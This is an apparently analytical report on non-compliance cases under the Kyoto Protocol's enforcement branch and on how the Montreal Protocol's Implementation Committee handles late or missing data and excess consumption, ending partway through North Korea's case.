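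Bulgaria (2010) protested in August that the branch had relied mainly on a visit from the previous autumn and had not taken later improvements into account. It also argued that the fast procedure gave a state no adequate chance to prove its progress and so made the final decision inevitable. The second complaint is stronger, because the branch had asked for another visit and a review of another inventory, and nobody could have provided those in the 47 days between the preliminary finding and the final decision. But the branch had considered the work plan and the government's account of its progress, and had concluded that too much remained to be done.

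The government had expected to earn €250 million from emissions trading that year, according to Energia.gr's *Bulgaria Suspended from CO2 Emissions Trading*, which cited the newspaper Dnevnik. The suspension covered the whole second half of 2010 and delayed any sales planned for those months, but the eventual loss may have been smaller than the forecast, because Bulgaria could sell units again once it regained its eligibility. The environment minister, Nona Karadzhova, called the old system's flaws "devastating", the Bulgarian news site Novinite reported.

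A government ordinance gave the new system a legal basis in September 2010, and reviewers returned in October. They found that the system now performed its required functions. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2011) describes the doubts that some members of the branch still had. Bulgaria had resubmitted many parts of its inventory after the deadline and had recalculated many figures at the reviewers' request, without explaining the changes in writing. Much of the system also depended on consultants with short contracts.

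Two of the reviewers came to Bonn to answer these concerns. They explained that the recalculations reflected better methods and data, and that Bulgaria's ability to make them on request showed that its system had improved. Bulgaria promised to keep the same consultants for two more years. The branch restored Bulgaria's eligibility on 4 February 2011, sooner than the experts had expected in May 2010.

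The branch also criticised the review report for not clearly explaining why some unresolved problems had not become new questions of implementation. It warned that reviewers could reach different conclusions if they read the same rule differently, and called for urgent attention to the problem. Greece had made a similar argument in 2008.

### Forests in Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania

Reviewers examined the 2010 inventories of Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania between 30 August and 25 September 2010, without visiting the countries. All three inventories had serious problems with the figures for forests and other land.

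States could offset some of their emissions with the carbon dioxide that growing forests absorb. In Romania's inventory, managed forests offset 23.4 percent of national emissions, so a poor method for estimating that absorption could distort the accounts as much as a mistake about a major industry. States had to cover five stores of carbon: plants above the ground, their roots, litter, dead wood and soil. They could leave one out only if they had verifiable information that it was not a net source of emissions. They also had to identify the land concerned, so that they did not count the same hectare as both new forest and managed forest.

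Kyoto's numerical tests did not cover errors in these figures, but a national system still had to be able to collect the data and apply the methods required for forest reporting.

Romania had not used the more detailed methods that the IPCC's guidance required for most of its key sources, and it had left out many smaller sources that had estimation methods. It had also documented its choices too poorly for reviewers to follow. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2011) on Romania, the government replied that the inventory was gradually improving and that it was adding staff and paying for five studies. The independent experts thought the studies might solve the problems, but they knew too little about the studies' design to be sure, and they doubted that Romania could make the improvements before 2012. The branch suspended Romania in August 2011 and accepted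 its recovery plan in November.

The reviewers also found that Ukraine's government had not given them access to all its archived data or responded properly to requests for clarification. Ukraine blamed miscommunication for the delays in providing confidential data. It said that it had left many categories of emissions unestimated to concentrate its resources on others, and that its 2011 inventory had far fewer gaps. Four research projects, two of them on forests and land, were due to finish that year.

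Ukraine's government asked the branch to wait for the first impressions of reviewers who would visit the country from 10 to 15 October 2011. The branch refused, as the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2011) on Ukraine records, and suspended Ukraine on 12 October, during the visit.

In their report, published three months later, the reviewers concluded that the national system performed its required functions and that Ukraine had demonstrated this during the week of the visit. The system may therefore have been working on the day the branch suspended Ukraine over the system's failings. The branch restored Ukraine's eligibility on 9 March 2012, after asking two of the reviewers to explain their recommendations. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X* (2012), one recommendation concerned a land-use mapping database.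 The reviewers explained that Ukraine would need it for accurate accounting at the end of the commitment period and could rely on other data until then.

Lithuania had redesigned its system before the branch took up its case. It said that reviewers who visited in September 2011 had found all the mandatory parts of the system in place, and that only the identification of land was still a problem. It argued that its action plan for fixing that problem was enough to close the case. The branch accepted that Lithuania seemed to have solved a number of problems and that the planned measures should solve the rest. But it concluded that the system did not comply while those measures were pending, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Final Decision* (2011) on Lithuania.

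### Opposite decisions in July 2012

The branch considered requests for restoration from Romania and Lithuania at the same meeting in Bonn. Reviewers had visited both countries in the same week of autumn 2011. In both cases they had raised no new question of implementation and had recommended further improvements. The branch restored Romania's eligibility on 13 July but refused to restore Lithuania's the next day.

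The two decisions depended on what remained to be done. The experts who advised on Romania said Romania's system already met the mandatory requirements and the recommendations would make it work better. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X Concerning the Request for Reinstatement* (2012) on Romania reports that the country supplied missing data while the reviewers were there, and that the experts took this as further evidence that the system worked.

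Lithuania still could not identify all the relevant land back to 1990 or show that it had avoided double counting. Its archive and hydrofluorocarbon data were also incomplete. The Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's 2012 decision on Lithuania, *Decision under Paragraph 2 of Section X Concerning the Request for Reinstatement*, acknowledges significant progress. The experts had seen signs of further progress in the 2012 inventory but wanted another visit to confirm it. So even when reviewers raised no new question, a state could not count on getting its eligibility back.

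Such a refusal was normally followed by another round of the expedited procedure. The branch realised that the report on the next visit would not be ready in time for it, so it allowed Lithuania to ask for the procedure not to begin. On 31 July it adopted the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision Not to Initiate the Expedited Procedure* (2012). This avoided the mismatch that Greece and Bulgaria had complained about between the timetable and the proof the branch required. The branch restored Lithuania's eligibility on 24 October, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Lithuania under the Kyoto Protocol*.

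### Slovakia and the last four cases

Slovakia's case came before the branch at the same July meeting. Reviewers had concluded that its national system failed to perform some of the specific functions the rules required, according to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision on Preliminary Examination* (2012). They had also raised a separate question about a disputed adjustment. The secretariat received both questions on 8 May 2012, and the branch adopted the Committee's *Preliminary Finding* (2012) on 14 July.

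The final decision followed on 17 August. The branch assessed Slovakia's recovery plan on 23 October in the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee's *Decision on the Review and Assessment of the Plan* (2012), and restored Lithuania's eligibility the next day.

The remaining four cases on the UNFCCC's list concern Ukraine, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein. Ukraine is the only state that appears twice, and its second case came after it regained eligibility in 2012. Kyoto's reporting duties also applied to very small administrations, such as those of Monaco and Liechtenstein, which have about 40,000 people each.

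### What counted as proof

To show that they now complied, all five suspended states had to let reviewers visit and examine an inventory that the improved system had produced. The branch wanted to know whether the staff could produce a sound inventory and answer questions about it, while laws, budgets and research contracts could show only that a government was serious about reform.

This was a sensible test of whether an office was working, but it made the length of a suspension depend on the reviewers' schedule. Greece spent 183 of its 210 days under suspension waiting for the new review report. Bulgaria waited 154 of 221 days, Romania 184 of 321 and Ukraine 93 of 149. Together, the four states spent about two-thirds of their time under suspension waiting for these reports.

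The number of days in the table is a poor guide to how bad each system was, because the suspended countries spent only part of that time making repairs. The team reviewing Romania had finished its visit by 1 October 2011 but did not publish its report until 27 February 2012. Romania asked for its eligibility back on 23 March and waited 112 days for a decision. Ukraine had the shortest suspension partly because its reviewers were already in the country when the suspension began.

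The evidence was often old by the time the branch acted on it. Lithuania's suspension came 15 months after the desk review that led to it, and Ukraine's 13 months after, because the fast procedure sped up only the last stage of the process. Both states had changed their systems in the meantime. The branch took those changes into account, but the old finding stood until the state had proved that they had worked and another review had confirmed it.

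### Handovers, shortages and good intentions

Greece attributed its failure to the unlucky timing of the visit, which had coincided with a change of staff. The branch accepted that this had happened. But a national system exists partly to keep the work going through such changes, as when a contractor leaves or an official retires, and the branch ordered Greece to show how it would maintain its system "through transitions".

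The branch did not excuse a shortage of staff or money either. Bulgaria had cited both, and Ukraine said the economic crisis had delayed funding for its research. These explanations were plausible, but earlier reviewers had repeatedly asked both countries for improvements, as they had asked Romania and Lithuania. The governments had had several years to find the money or seek help.

Ukraine also asked for leniency as a country in transition to a market economy. The treaty allows such countries some flexibility, but the branch replied that only the governing body of all Kyoto's members could grant it, and that this body had made no decision allowing the branch to delay a suspension.

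Romania argued that suspension was disproportionate. The branch replied that the rules already dealt with proportionality by attaching different consequences to different kinds of non-compliance. On this view, any state with an inadequate national system had to lose its eligibility, regardless of how serious the system's problems were.

Romania and Ukraine also objected to how reviewers had treated them, and Lithuania complained of delays. The branch answered that it had no mandate to judge whether reviewers had followed their own guidelines, and that delays in a review neither excused a failure nor made it less serious. This left a gap, because a state could dispute facts with the reviewers while they were drafting their report, but the branch would not rule on a complaint that they had broken their guidelines.

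All three states asked for their cases to be transferred to the facilitative branch. The enforcement branch refused each time, because it considered a transfer inappropriate while a state still had unresolved problems with a mandatory requirement. Almost any state with a faulty national system still had such problems by the time its case reached the branch, so the power to refer cases for help had little practical use.

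The branch never accused any of the five governments of bad faith. It praised the "willingness and commitment" of Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine and Lithuania in the same decisions that suspended them. It was more flexible about unfinished work once reviewers had confirmed that the mandatory parts of a country's inventory system functioned. Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine regained their eligibility before they had carried out everything in their plans, and the branch trusted them to finish the rest and report on it in later inventories.

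## Croatia's disputed base year and Canada's late registry

Croatia appears alongside Greece and Bulgaria in lists of Kyoto's enforcement cases, but its dispute was about whether it could add 3.5 million tonnes to its 1990 emissions when it calculated its assigned amount. The government and the reviewers agreed on what the country had emitted that year, so the inventory was not the problem.

### Where the 3.5 million tonnes came from

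Yugoslavia had a single energy system and built its coal-fired power stations near the mines, none of which were in Croatia. Croatia therefore invested in power stations in Serbia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and used their electricity. In 1990, fossil-fuelled plants in Croatia generated only 27 percent of the electricity it consumed, according to the case papers in UNFCCC's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (2010). Inventories count emissions in the country where they occur, so Croatia's 1990 total left out many of the emissions from the electricity it used. When Yugoslavia broke up, Croatia had a low base-year total and needed new sources of power.

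Croatia took the problem to the members of the 1992 UN climate convention, Kyoto's parent treaty. According to Boromisa and Tisma (2007), in *The Kyoto Protocol*, Croatia asked to add 4.46 million tonnes, or 14 percent, to its 1990 emissions level. In November 2006 the members allowed 3.5 million tonnes in decision 7/CP.12, which covered Croatia's commitments under the Convention and did not mention Kyoto. Croatia ratified Kyoto the following spring, with a limit of 95 percent of its base-year emissions.

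The figures that Croatia gave the enforcement branch in 2009 show what was at stake, in millions of tonnes:

| | With the addition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 34.8 | 31.3 |
| Average yearly limit (95 percent) | 33.1 | 29.8 |
| Assigned amount for five years | 165.5 | 148.9 |
| Minimum reserve of units | 149.0 | 134.0 |

The addition was worth 16.6 million emission units. Croatia emitted 32.4 million tonnes in 2007, 2 percent below its yearly limit with the addition and 8.8 percent above its limit without it. It promised it would have no surplus to sell. Without the addition, it expected to exceed its five-year limit by 21 to 25 million tonnes, and the penalty would have raised the amount it owed to about 30 million tonnes, nearly a full year's emissions.

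### The argument over the rule

The reviewers concluded that the addition broke the rules for calculating the assigned amount and the rules for the reserve, which depends on that amount. The committee received both questions on 27 August 2009. The branch heard Croatia in October, adopted a preliminary finding of non-compliance two days later and confirmed it on 26 November by nine votes, with one abstention.

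The branch relied on the wording of Article 3 of Kyoto. Paragraph 5 let countries moving to a market economy replace 1990 with another historical year or period. Paragraph 6 let Kyoto's assembly give them flexibility in other duties, but not in their emission limits. Neither paragraph let a state add tonnes to its base year. The branch also held that the Convention's assembly and Kyoto's assembly were separate bodies, so a decision by one did not automatically apply under the other, even though every member of Kyoto also belonged to the Convention.

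Croatia replied that the branch had read the treaty too literally. It said paragraph 5 was meant to give each country in transition a fair starting point, and a change of year was only one way to do that. It argued that every member of Kyoto had already accepted the 3.5 million tonnes at the Convention's assembly, so it made no sense to ask the same governments again. Croatia also said it would not have ratified Kyoto without the decision. It probably had other reasons to ratify as well, since Boromisa and Tisma describe carrying out the Kyoto Protocol as a "must" for a country that wanted to join the European Union.

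Croatia's best argument was a comparison with five other transition economies. Bulgaria and Romania used 1989 as their base year, Poland used 1988, Slovenia used 1986, and Hungary used the average of 1985 to 1987. Croatia calculated that such changes had raised base-year emissions by 9 to 23 percent, compared with 11 percent for its own addition. The Convention's assembly had given all five countries permission, and nobody had asked them to have that permission confirmed under Kyoto. Croatia also cited a 2001 decision in which the same assembly let Iceland exclude up to 1.6 million tonnes of industrial carbon dioxide a year from its total.

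The branch answered that neither Slovenia nor Iceland had received permission to add tonnes to a base year. It was not considering whether their arrangements were valid under Kyoto, and it had no mandate to judge whether reviewers treated states equally.

### Was the branch right?

Going by the treaty's wording, Croatia's addition to its base year did not carry over to Kyoto. Paragraph 5 refers directly to the 1996 decision that gave Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland and Romania their base years. Iceland's decision expressly covered Kyoto's first commitment period, but Croatia's covered only the Convention. The governments that approved Croatia's addition in 2006 could have extended it to Kyoto through Kyoto's assembly, which first met in 2005. That assembly did not yet exist when Slovenia and Iceland received their permissions.

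The European Union's delegation said after the 2006 vote that Croatia could not use the decision to meet its Kyoto target, which is also evidence that the limit was deliberate. Croatia argued that a remark made after the vote had no legal force, but the remark still undermines Croatia's claim that every government had already agreed to allow it higher emissions under Kyoto.

The addition would also have made Croatia's base year harder to compare with its later inventories. Croatia wanted to count emissions from foreign power stations in its base year, but its inventories for 2008 to 2012 would not include emissions from imported electricity. The other five countries had each chosen a real period and counted what they had emitted at home. Croatia said that no historical year would solve its problem.

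The branch was less convincing on Slovenia. It read paragraph 5 as requiring Kyoto's assembly to approve any base year not covered by the 1996 decision. Slovenia's permission dated from 1998 and had no such approval, yet Slovenia used 1986 as its base year without difficulty. The branch could have explained why this precedent did not help Croatia without ruling on Slovenia's compliance. It declined to discuss the precedent, which left a reasonable complaint about unequal treatment unanswered.

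Still, the branch left a political solution open. It acknowledged that Kyoto's assembly had never addressed the effects of Yugoslavia's break-up on Croatia, and it twice suggested that Croatia raise them there. It was right for governments to make that choice, because if the branch had accepted Croatia's argument, a committee of ten would have created 16.6 million units that Kyoto's members had not approved under Kyoto.

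### An appeal with little chance

Decision 27/CMP.1 allowed a state to appeal to Kyoto's assembly only if the branch's decision related to its emission limit and the state believed it had been denied due process. The state had 45 days to appeal. Croatia received the decision on 1 December 2009 and appealed on 14 January 2010, one day before the deadline.

The appeal probably met neither condition. The branch had ruled on how to calculate Croatia's assigned amount, not on whether Croatia had exceeded it, although the calculation largely determines whether it had. Most of the appeal concerned what the treaty means, which is a question of law rather than fair procedure.

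Two of Croatia's complaints were about procedure. It said the branch had relied on the European Union's remark without explaining how it interpreted the remark or letting Croatia respond in writing. It also objected to Tuomas Kuokkanen, an alternate member of the branch who had belonged to the EU delegation when it made the remark. Kuokkanen took part in discussing the preliminary finding, but UNFCCC does not list him among those who adopted it or worked on the final decision. Under the committee's rules, members were to avoid even apparent conflicts of interest, so this second objection had some merit.

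For Croatia's appeal to succeed, three-quarters of the parties present and voting had to agree to override the branch. The case would then have gone back to the branch, so winning would not have directly restored Croatia's rights. The branch's decision stood in the meantime, and the assembly would not meet until the end of November 2010. Croatia withdrew the appeal before the assembly ruled.

In November 2011 the branch found that Croatia's plan could solve the problem but did not yet meet all the requirements. On 27 December Croatia sent a revised plan that accepted the reviewers' figures. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* describes this as Croatia withdrawing its disagreement with the reviewers. Three days later the secretariat confirmed that the figures were in Kyoto's accounting database, and the branch restored Croatia's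 eligibility on 8 February 2012, according to the UNFCCC. Croatia had been ineligible for 804 days, two and a half times as long as Romania, although the remedy was to accept two figures.

### Canada's registry

Canada's case in 2008 concerned its national registry, a system for holding emission units that every state needed and engineers could test. Canada had no registry when reviewers visited. When they published their report on 11 April 2008, Canada still had none connected to the international log that checked transfers between countries.

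Canada blamed the delay in its registry on procurement procedures. But it did not start those procedures until 5 July 2007, almost four months after submitting the initial report that should have described the registry, so the delay was largely its own doing.

The branch held a hearing on 14 June 2008. Two days earlier, the secretariat had published an independent assessment of the new registry. The assessors found its transaction procedures, security and data storage adequate, apart from minor limitations that Canada had to fix before using the registry. The branch's expert advisers said that this assessment and Canada's written description would have been enough for reviewers to approve the registry. On 15 June the branch decided by consensus not to proceed with the case, even though Canada did not expect the registry to go live until around the end of the year.

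The branch nevertheless recorded that Canada had been in non-compliance on the day the review report came out. Canada asked it to delete that sentence, arguing that the rules let the branch decide only whether a state "is not in compliance", not whether it had been in the past. The branch's chair had the secretariat reply that the case was closed, and the committee printed Canada's objection in its annual report (UNFCCC).

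Canada had a point about penalties, since the branch could not reasonably suspend a state for a fault that no longer existed. But the branch had imposed no penalty. If it had also erased the finding, a state could have missed a deadline, waited for a case to begin and still had no finding on its record.

Three months earlier, Greece had tried to show the same branch that it had repaired its national system. In both cases the branch asked whether the state had been in breach when the reviewers finished their report and whether it had since solved the problem. Both states had been in breach, but only Canada could prove in time that it had fixed the problem. Assessors can run trial transactions through a registry before anyone uses it, but no equivalent test existed for Greece's new team, whose work reviewers had not yet examined.

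The difference in treatment was therefore justified, although it favoured states whose faults were easy to test. A working registry also did not reduce Canada's emissions. In February 2012 the facilitative branch offered to discuss a warning that Canada might miss its target. Canada, which had already given notice that it was leaving Kyoto, replied that there would be little value in talking.

### Slovakia's fourteen adjustments

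After visiting Slovakia in August 2011, reviewers proposed 14 adjustments to the estimates in its inventory for 2008 and 2009. Nine concerned road transport and five fluorinated gases in products such as foam, fire extinguishers and inhalers. Slovakia formally rejected the adjustments on 17 April 2012, according to UNFCCC (2012), and the dispute went to the enforcement branch.

The adjustments would have raised Slovakia's reported emissions by 0.8 percent in each year (396,000 tonnes in 2008 and about 350,000 in 2009), far below the 7 percent threshold for losing eligibility. The branch settled the dispute on 14 July 2012 in the UNFCCC's *Decision on a disagreement whether to apply adjustments to inventories* (2012).

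For road transport, Slovakia had used a computer model called COPERT IV but had not explained the values it entered. The reviewers proposed adjustments because they could not check the results, not because they had shown them to be wrong. At the hearing Slovakia explained its values, the experts accepted the explanation, and the branch dropped all nine adjustments.

Slovakia had reported that the fluorinated gas emissions in question did not occur. The reviewers thought this unlikely because most developed countries had such emissions, including neighbours with similar economies. Slovakia objected that this ignored its national circumstances. The reviewers replied that it could rely on those circumstances if it explained them adequately. Slovakia then accepted the five adjustments.

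Neither disagreement had to reach the branch. The experts said Slovakia could have avoided all the adjustments by answering the reviewers' questions properly during the review. They saw its failure to do so as a sign of a structural problem in its national system, but Slovakia denied having such a problem. The reviewers had found that the system lacked leadership and depended on outside experts who gathered data through personal contacts.

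The branch found Slovakia in non-compliance but let it keep its right to trade. According to the Kyoto Protocol Compliance Committee, Slovakia had a national system in place, but some of its functions had suffered a "partial operational impairment" during the review. A year earlier, the branch had rejected Romania's argument that suspension was disproportionate. This time it distinguished a weak system from one that failed the eligibility requirement, but it set no threshold that would let other states predict how it would rule. Slovakia still had to pass another visit and a review of a new inventory. The decision closing its case came in July 2013, almost eleven months after the final finding, according to the Climate Litigation Database.

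### Trading while the argument continues

The two sides in Croatia's case already agreed on the data, so more data could not have settled it. They needed someone with authority to interpret the rule. Canada needed a test to confirm that it had repaired a known fault, and Greece needed reviewers to watch its new team at work. Yet Croatia and Greece lost the same trading rights, Croatia over its legal argument and Greece because its inventory system was unreliable.

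Much of Croatia's long exclusion was its own choice, since it could have accepted the reviewers' figures in 2009. But nobody disputed that it was entitled to at least 148.9 million tonnes. If Croatia had been free to trade on that basis while it argued for the other 16.6 million, buyers would have faced no extra risk from the dispute. The eligibility rules did not provide for this, because a state's assigned amount first had to be calculated and recorded correctly. Allowing such trading might encourage states to prolong weak legal arguments, but they would gain little if the lower figure applied until they won.

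## How the Montreal Protocol handles missing and late data

A state that misses a reporting deadline under the Montreal Protocol gets reminders. If it still sends nothing, the other parties name it in a decision and ask for the data again, but it normally keeps its rights. The parties adopted this non-compliance procedure in Copenhagen in 1992, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), and did not suspend any state's rights under it until 2025. The procedure's official aim is an "amicable solution" that respects the treaty's provisions.

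### Three ways to start a case

A government that doubts another state's compliance can write to the Ozone Secretariat with supporting information. The Secretariat sends the complaint to the other state, which normally has three months to reply, and then passes the complaint and any reply to the Implementation Committee. Governments have a reason to avoid this route, since it means formally accusing a trading partner.

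The Secretariat can also start a case itself. Its staff check the yearly reports for missing data and figures above a limit, then ask the state to explain. If the state does not respond within three months, or if administrative or diplomatic contacts do not settle the matter, the Secretariat informs the committee. According to the Ozone Secretariat, four of the five new cases of possible excess consumption came before the committee this way in October 2025.

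Tajikistan's case shows how slow the process can be. The country reported its 2023 data on 28 October 2024, four weeks late, and the Secretariat wrote to it about its high HFC consumption on 25 July 2025. The parties declared it in non-compliance in November 2025, 22 months after the end of 2023. By then Tajikistan had also reported excess consumption for 2024, but the decision covered only 2023 because the Secretariat had not written about the 2024 figure until 8 October and the three months had not run out.

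A state can also report itself if it concludes that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. Israel did this when it filed its 2024 data on 30 September 2025, the last permitted day, and admitted that it had exceeded its HCFC limit. The committee gave it until 31 March 2026 to submit a plan for returning to compliance. Israel submitted one a day before the deadline, and its representative came to the July meeting to answer questions. By then it could also report that its consumption, weighted by ozone-depleting potential, had fallen from 4.33 tonnes in 2024 to 0.47 in 2025. The committee still sent the parties a draft decision that declared Israel in non-compliance for 2024.

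The committee normally meets twice a year. It can invite a state to send a representative but cannot require it to do so. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and a Secretariat official told members in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done so. It works from letters, national data and information from UN agencies working in the country. Under Kyoto, by contrast, expert reviewers visited every state at least once in five years.

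After discussing a case, the committee can close it, ask the state for more information or send a draft decision to the Meeting of the Parties. The Meeting tends to follow the committee's advice. In November 2025 it adopted all nine decisions the committee had proposed, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

### Assistance, cautions and suspension

The parties can choose from an indicative list of three measures, A, B and C. Measure A is assistance, including money, training, technology and help with collecting and reporting data. Measure B is a caution. Measure C suspends specific rights and privileges under the treaty, such as the right to trade in a controlled substance.

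The Montreal Protocol has no rule that ties a particular failure to a particular measure. Under Kyoto, a state could work out in advance whether it would lose the right to trade if it left a source out of its inventory. A Montreal party cannot predict the consequences in this way, but the other parties can take its circumstances into account.

The parties often combine assistance with a caution, as the committee proposed for Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. In 2024 the country consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, 82 percent above its limit. The government blamed a volcanic eruption in 2021 and the building boom that followed the pandemic. Its first plan would have brought the country back within its limit in 2034. Many committee members found that too slow, and one suggested 2029. The parties asked for a new plan.

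The government prepared the second plan with help from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and promised to return to compliance by 2027. It had already cut consumption to 17,599 tonnes in 2025, well below the limit of 25,280, by restricting imports. But this left too little refrigerant for servicing equipment, so the plan allows 36,002 tonnes in 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The plan the committee recommended would therefore put the country over its treaty limit again for a year.

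Under the draft decision, the other parties would treat the country as a member in good standing as long as it was working towards its targets, and it would continue to receive assistance. They would also caution it that they would consider measure C if it failed to return to compliance. The committee used almost the same wording for Israel, which is not an Article 5 party and so is not eligible for support from the Multilateral Fund. The wording therefore seems to be a standard formula, and a caution by itself does not mean a suspension is close.

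### A year of waiting for the 2024 data

All of these cases began with a figure that was too high. When the figure is missing, the parties have usually done less. Their reports for 2024 came in as follows:

| Date | Parties that had reported, out of 198 |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 (requested date) | 74 |
| 30 September 2025 (legal deadline) | 170 |
| 31 October 2025 | 194 |
| July 2026 | 197 |

28 parties missed the deadline, but 24 of them reported within the next month. When the committee met on 31 October, the Secretariat's presentation still listed 13 as missing, including Honduras, Myanmar and Syria. One member asked how much consumption the 13 accounted for, and the Secretariat's representative said he would answer privately. The question matters because a count of parties gives Iceland the same weight as a major producer.

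In earlier years, the committee left the number of reporting parties open in its draft decision so that a state could still report during the Meeting of the Parties and be counted. Legal advisers objected that this made the text look open to renegotiation. In 2025, the committee therefore used the number as of 31 October, the day before it adopted its recommendations.

Armenia, the Comoros, Iceland and Sao Tome and Principe had still not reported by that date. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/8*, the Meeting of the Parties noted "with concern" that they were in non-compliance with their reporting duties. It urged them to send their data as soon as possible and asked the committee to review their cases again at its next meeting. It did not offer new assistance, issue a caution or suspend any rights.

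The finding applied only until the Secretariat received the missing data, so a state could end its non-compliance by sending in its forms, without a vote, a visit or a review of how it had compiled the figures. Greece, by contrast, lost its Kyoto trading rights in 2008 even after it had submitted an inventory on time. The Montreal approach gives a late state a strong reason to report quickly but does much less to find out whether it will be late again.

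Armenia was the only one of the four that still had not reported when the committee met in July 2026, more than nine months after the deadline. The committee urged it to report by 15 September, in time for the next meeting, and the Secretariat promised to send a reminder shortly before that date. Under Kyoto, a state could lose its trading rights if it submitted its inventory more than six weeks late.

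Armenia's representative attended the committee's October 2025 meeting to discuss a separate request to revise the country's HFC baseline, and acknowledged gaps in its past control of these chemicals. When a government is already talking to the committee and admits such gaps, help with its records would probably do more than a suspension to produce a reliable report.

A report can also be incomplete. Côte d'Ivoire reported its 2023 figures for other substances but not for HFCs, and the parties named it in their 2024 decision on missing data. The committee asked for the HFC figures by 15 September 2025. Côte d'Ivoire supplied them, and the committee thanked the country and took no further action.

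The committee may ask states that are already following a plan of action to report data before it is legally due. In July 2026 it asked Kazakhstan to report its 2025 data by 15 September, two weeks before the treaty's deadline. Kazakhstan's plan allowed no HCFC consumption in 2025 except for a few specific uses, and the committee wanted to check at its next meeting whether the country had complied.

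Some governments want to put more pressure on parties that report late. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026), Australia, Canada, the European Union, Norway and Switzerland proposed that the Secretariat name each year the parties that missed the 30 September deadline. The November 2025 decision named only the four parties that had still not reported a month after the deadline. Under the proposed rule, all 28 late parties would have been named, including the 24 that reported in October.

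The proposal was part of a longer text on licensing, data reporting and illegal trade. The parties discussed these subjects in Kigali in November 2026 but could not agree on a decision, and they will return to them in 2027, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

### Blank cells, online forms and outside help

Much of the work of getting complete data never reaches the Meeting of the Parties. For example, the Secretariat asks parties about cells they left blank, and over the past ten years every such party has confirmed that it meant zero. The queries are still useful because a blank cell can't show that a country imported none of a chemical, and a written answer commits the government to that claim. The Secretariat says far fewer parties now submit forms with blank cells than in earlier years, although the number has hardly changed since about 2018.

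Parties can also report online. Of the 194 that had filed their Article 7 data for 2024 by the end of October 2025, 123 used the Ozone Secretariat's online system. In January 2025 the Multilateral Fund opened a separate system for the reports that Article 5 parties send it on their national programmes, and 126 parties used it for their 2024 data. This system lets officials compare new figures with their country's earlier ones and spot irregularities before they submit the data. The Fund's staff say they have seen fewer errors since it opened, which is encouraging, though they have had only two rounds of reports to judge from.

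Reporting through two systems also burdens small offices. The five sponsors of the failed proposal wanted the two secretariats to look for a coordinated approach. A separate proposal, made by Cameroon for the African states, would have asked the Fund's executive committee to assess what further training developing countries needed in data reporting, licensing and dealing with illegal trade.

UNEP, the UN Development Programme, the UN Industrial Development Organization and the World Bank carry out the Fund's projects. Their staff attend the committee's meetings and can often explain why a government has not replied. UNEP also runs a Compliance Assistance Programme, which brings officials together in regional networks and helps them collect and check their figures. In July 2026 the committee urged six parties with overdue HFC baseline data to work with these agencies where appropriate.

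The committee also adapts its deadlines to events in a country. Djibouti had drafted a decree to set up its licensing system for HFCs, but the ministerial commission that had to consider the decree stopped meeting during a presidential election campaign. The commission expected to resume at the end of September 2026, so one committee member asked for a deadline that Djibouti could meet, and the committee chose 15 October.

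### Poor reporting in the early 1990s

Missing reports were a much larger problem when the committee began its work. In November 1993 the parties urged those that had not reported to do so as soon as possible, and reminded all parties of the nine-month deadline. They also noted with satisfaction that every party that had reported had met its obligations to control production and consumption, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/6*. This was limited evidence of success because it excluded the states that had not reported, and a government that knew it was over its limit had the most to lose by reporting.

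From 1993 the committee spent more of its time on individual cases, which at first mostly concerned missing data. In 16 cases it invited parties to explain why they had persistently failed to report, and four of them did not cooperate.

The parties then made the treaty's benefits for developing countries depend on reporting. To qualify under Article 5, a developing country had to consume less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year. A country that did not report its consumption could not show that it qualified, so the parties had classified some countries under Article 5 only temporarily.

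The parties limited this arrangement on 7 October 1994, according to *Decision VI/5* (1994) on InforMEA, a UN portal for environmental treaties. A temporary classification could last two years. After that, the parties would extend it only if the country reported its data or had asked for help from both the Implementation Committee and the Fund's executive committee, and in that case the extension could last no more than two further years.

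According to the Ozone Secretariat, a country could also lose the status sooner if it failed to report its base-year data within a year after the executive committee approved its country programme and its "institutional strengthening" (the Fund's term for support to the government office that runs the programme). The Meeting of the Parties could make an exception.

This was a serious threat, because a country that lost the status would face the earlier deadlines for developed countries without the Fund's money. But the one-year period began only after the executive committee had approved support for the office that would compile the figures. The committee could also consider projects from countries with temporary status, so they could apply for help before reporting. The rule therefore put pressure on governments that could report but didn't, and gave the others time to build up an office.

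The rule was also easier to justify than a fine, because only countries with low consumption were entitled to the special treatment, and a country that sent no data had not shown that its consumption was low. The rule did not cover countries that had already shown this and later missed a yearly report, and the same reasoning would not have justified taking away their status.

### North Korea's excess consumption and production

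In November 2025 the parties used measure C for the first time, suspending trade in HCFCs with North Korea because it had exceeded its limits. North Korea had reported the figures that showed the breach, but it made its position worse by failing to answer repeated requests for an explanation.

The case began with its data for 2019, when it both produced and consumed too much. In 2020 the parties accepted a plan of action under which North Korea would return to compliance in 2023, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* records. The plan set yearly ceilings for 2021 to 2023, and the treaty's ordinary limits would apply again from 2024. In tonnes weighted by ozone-depleting potential, its limits and reported figures for the years in which it exceeded them were:

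| Year | Production limit | Reported production | Consumption limit | Reported consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 24.80 | 26.95 | 70.20 | 72.27 |
| 2021 | 24.80 | 24.81 | 58.00 | 58.03 |
| 2023 | 0 | 24.77 | 33.20 | 57.76 |
| 2024 | 17.90 | 21.61 | 50.70 | 51.43 |

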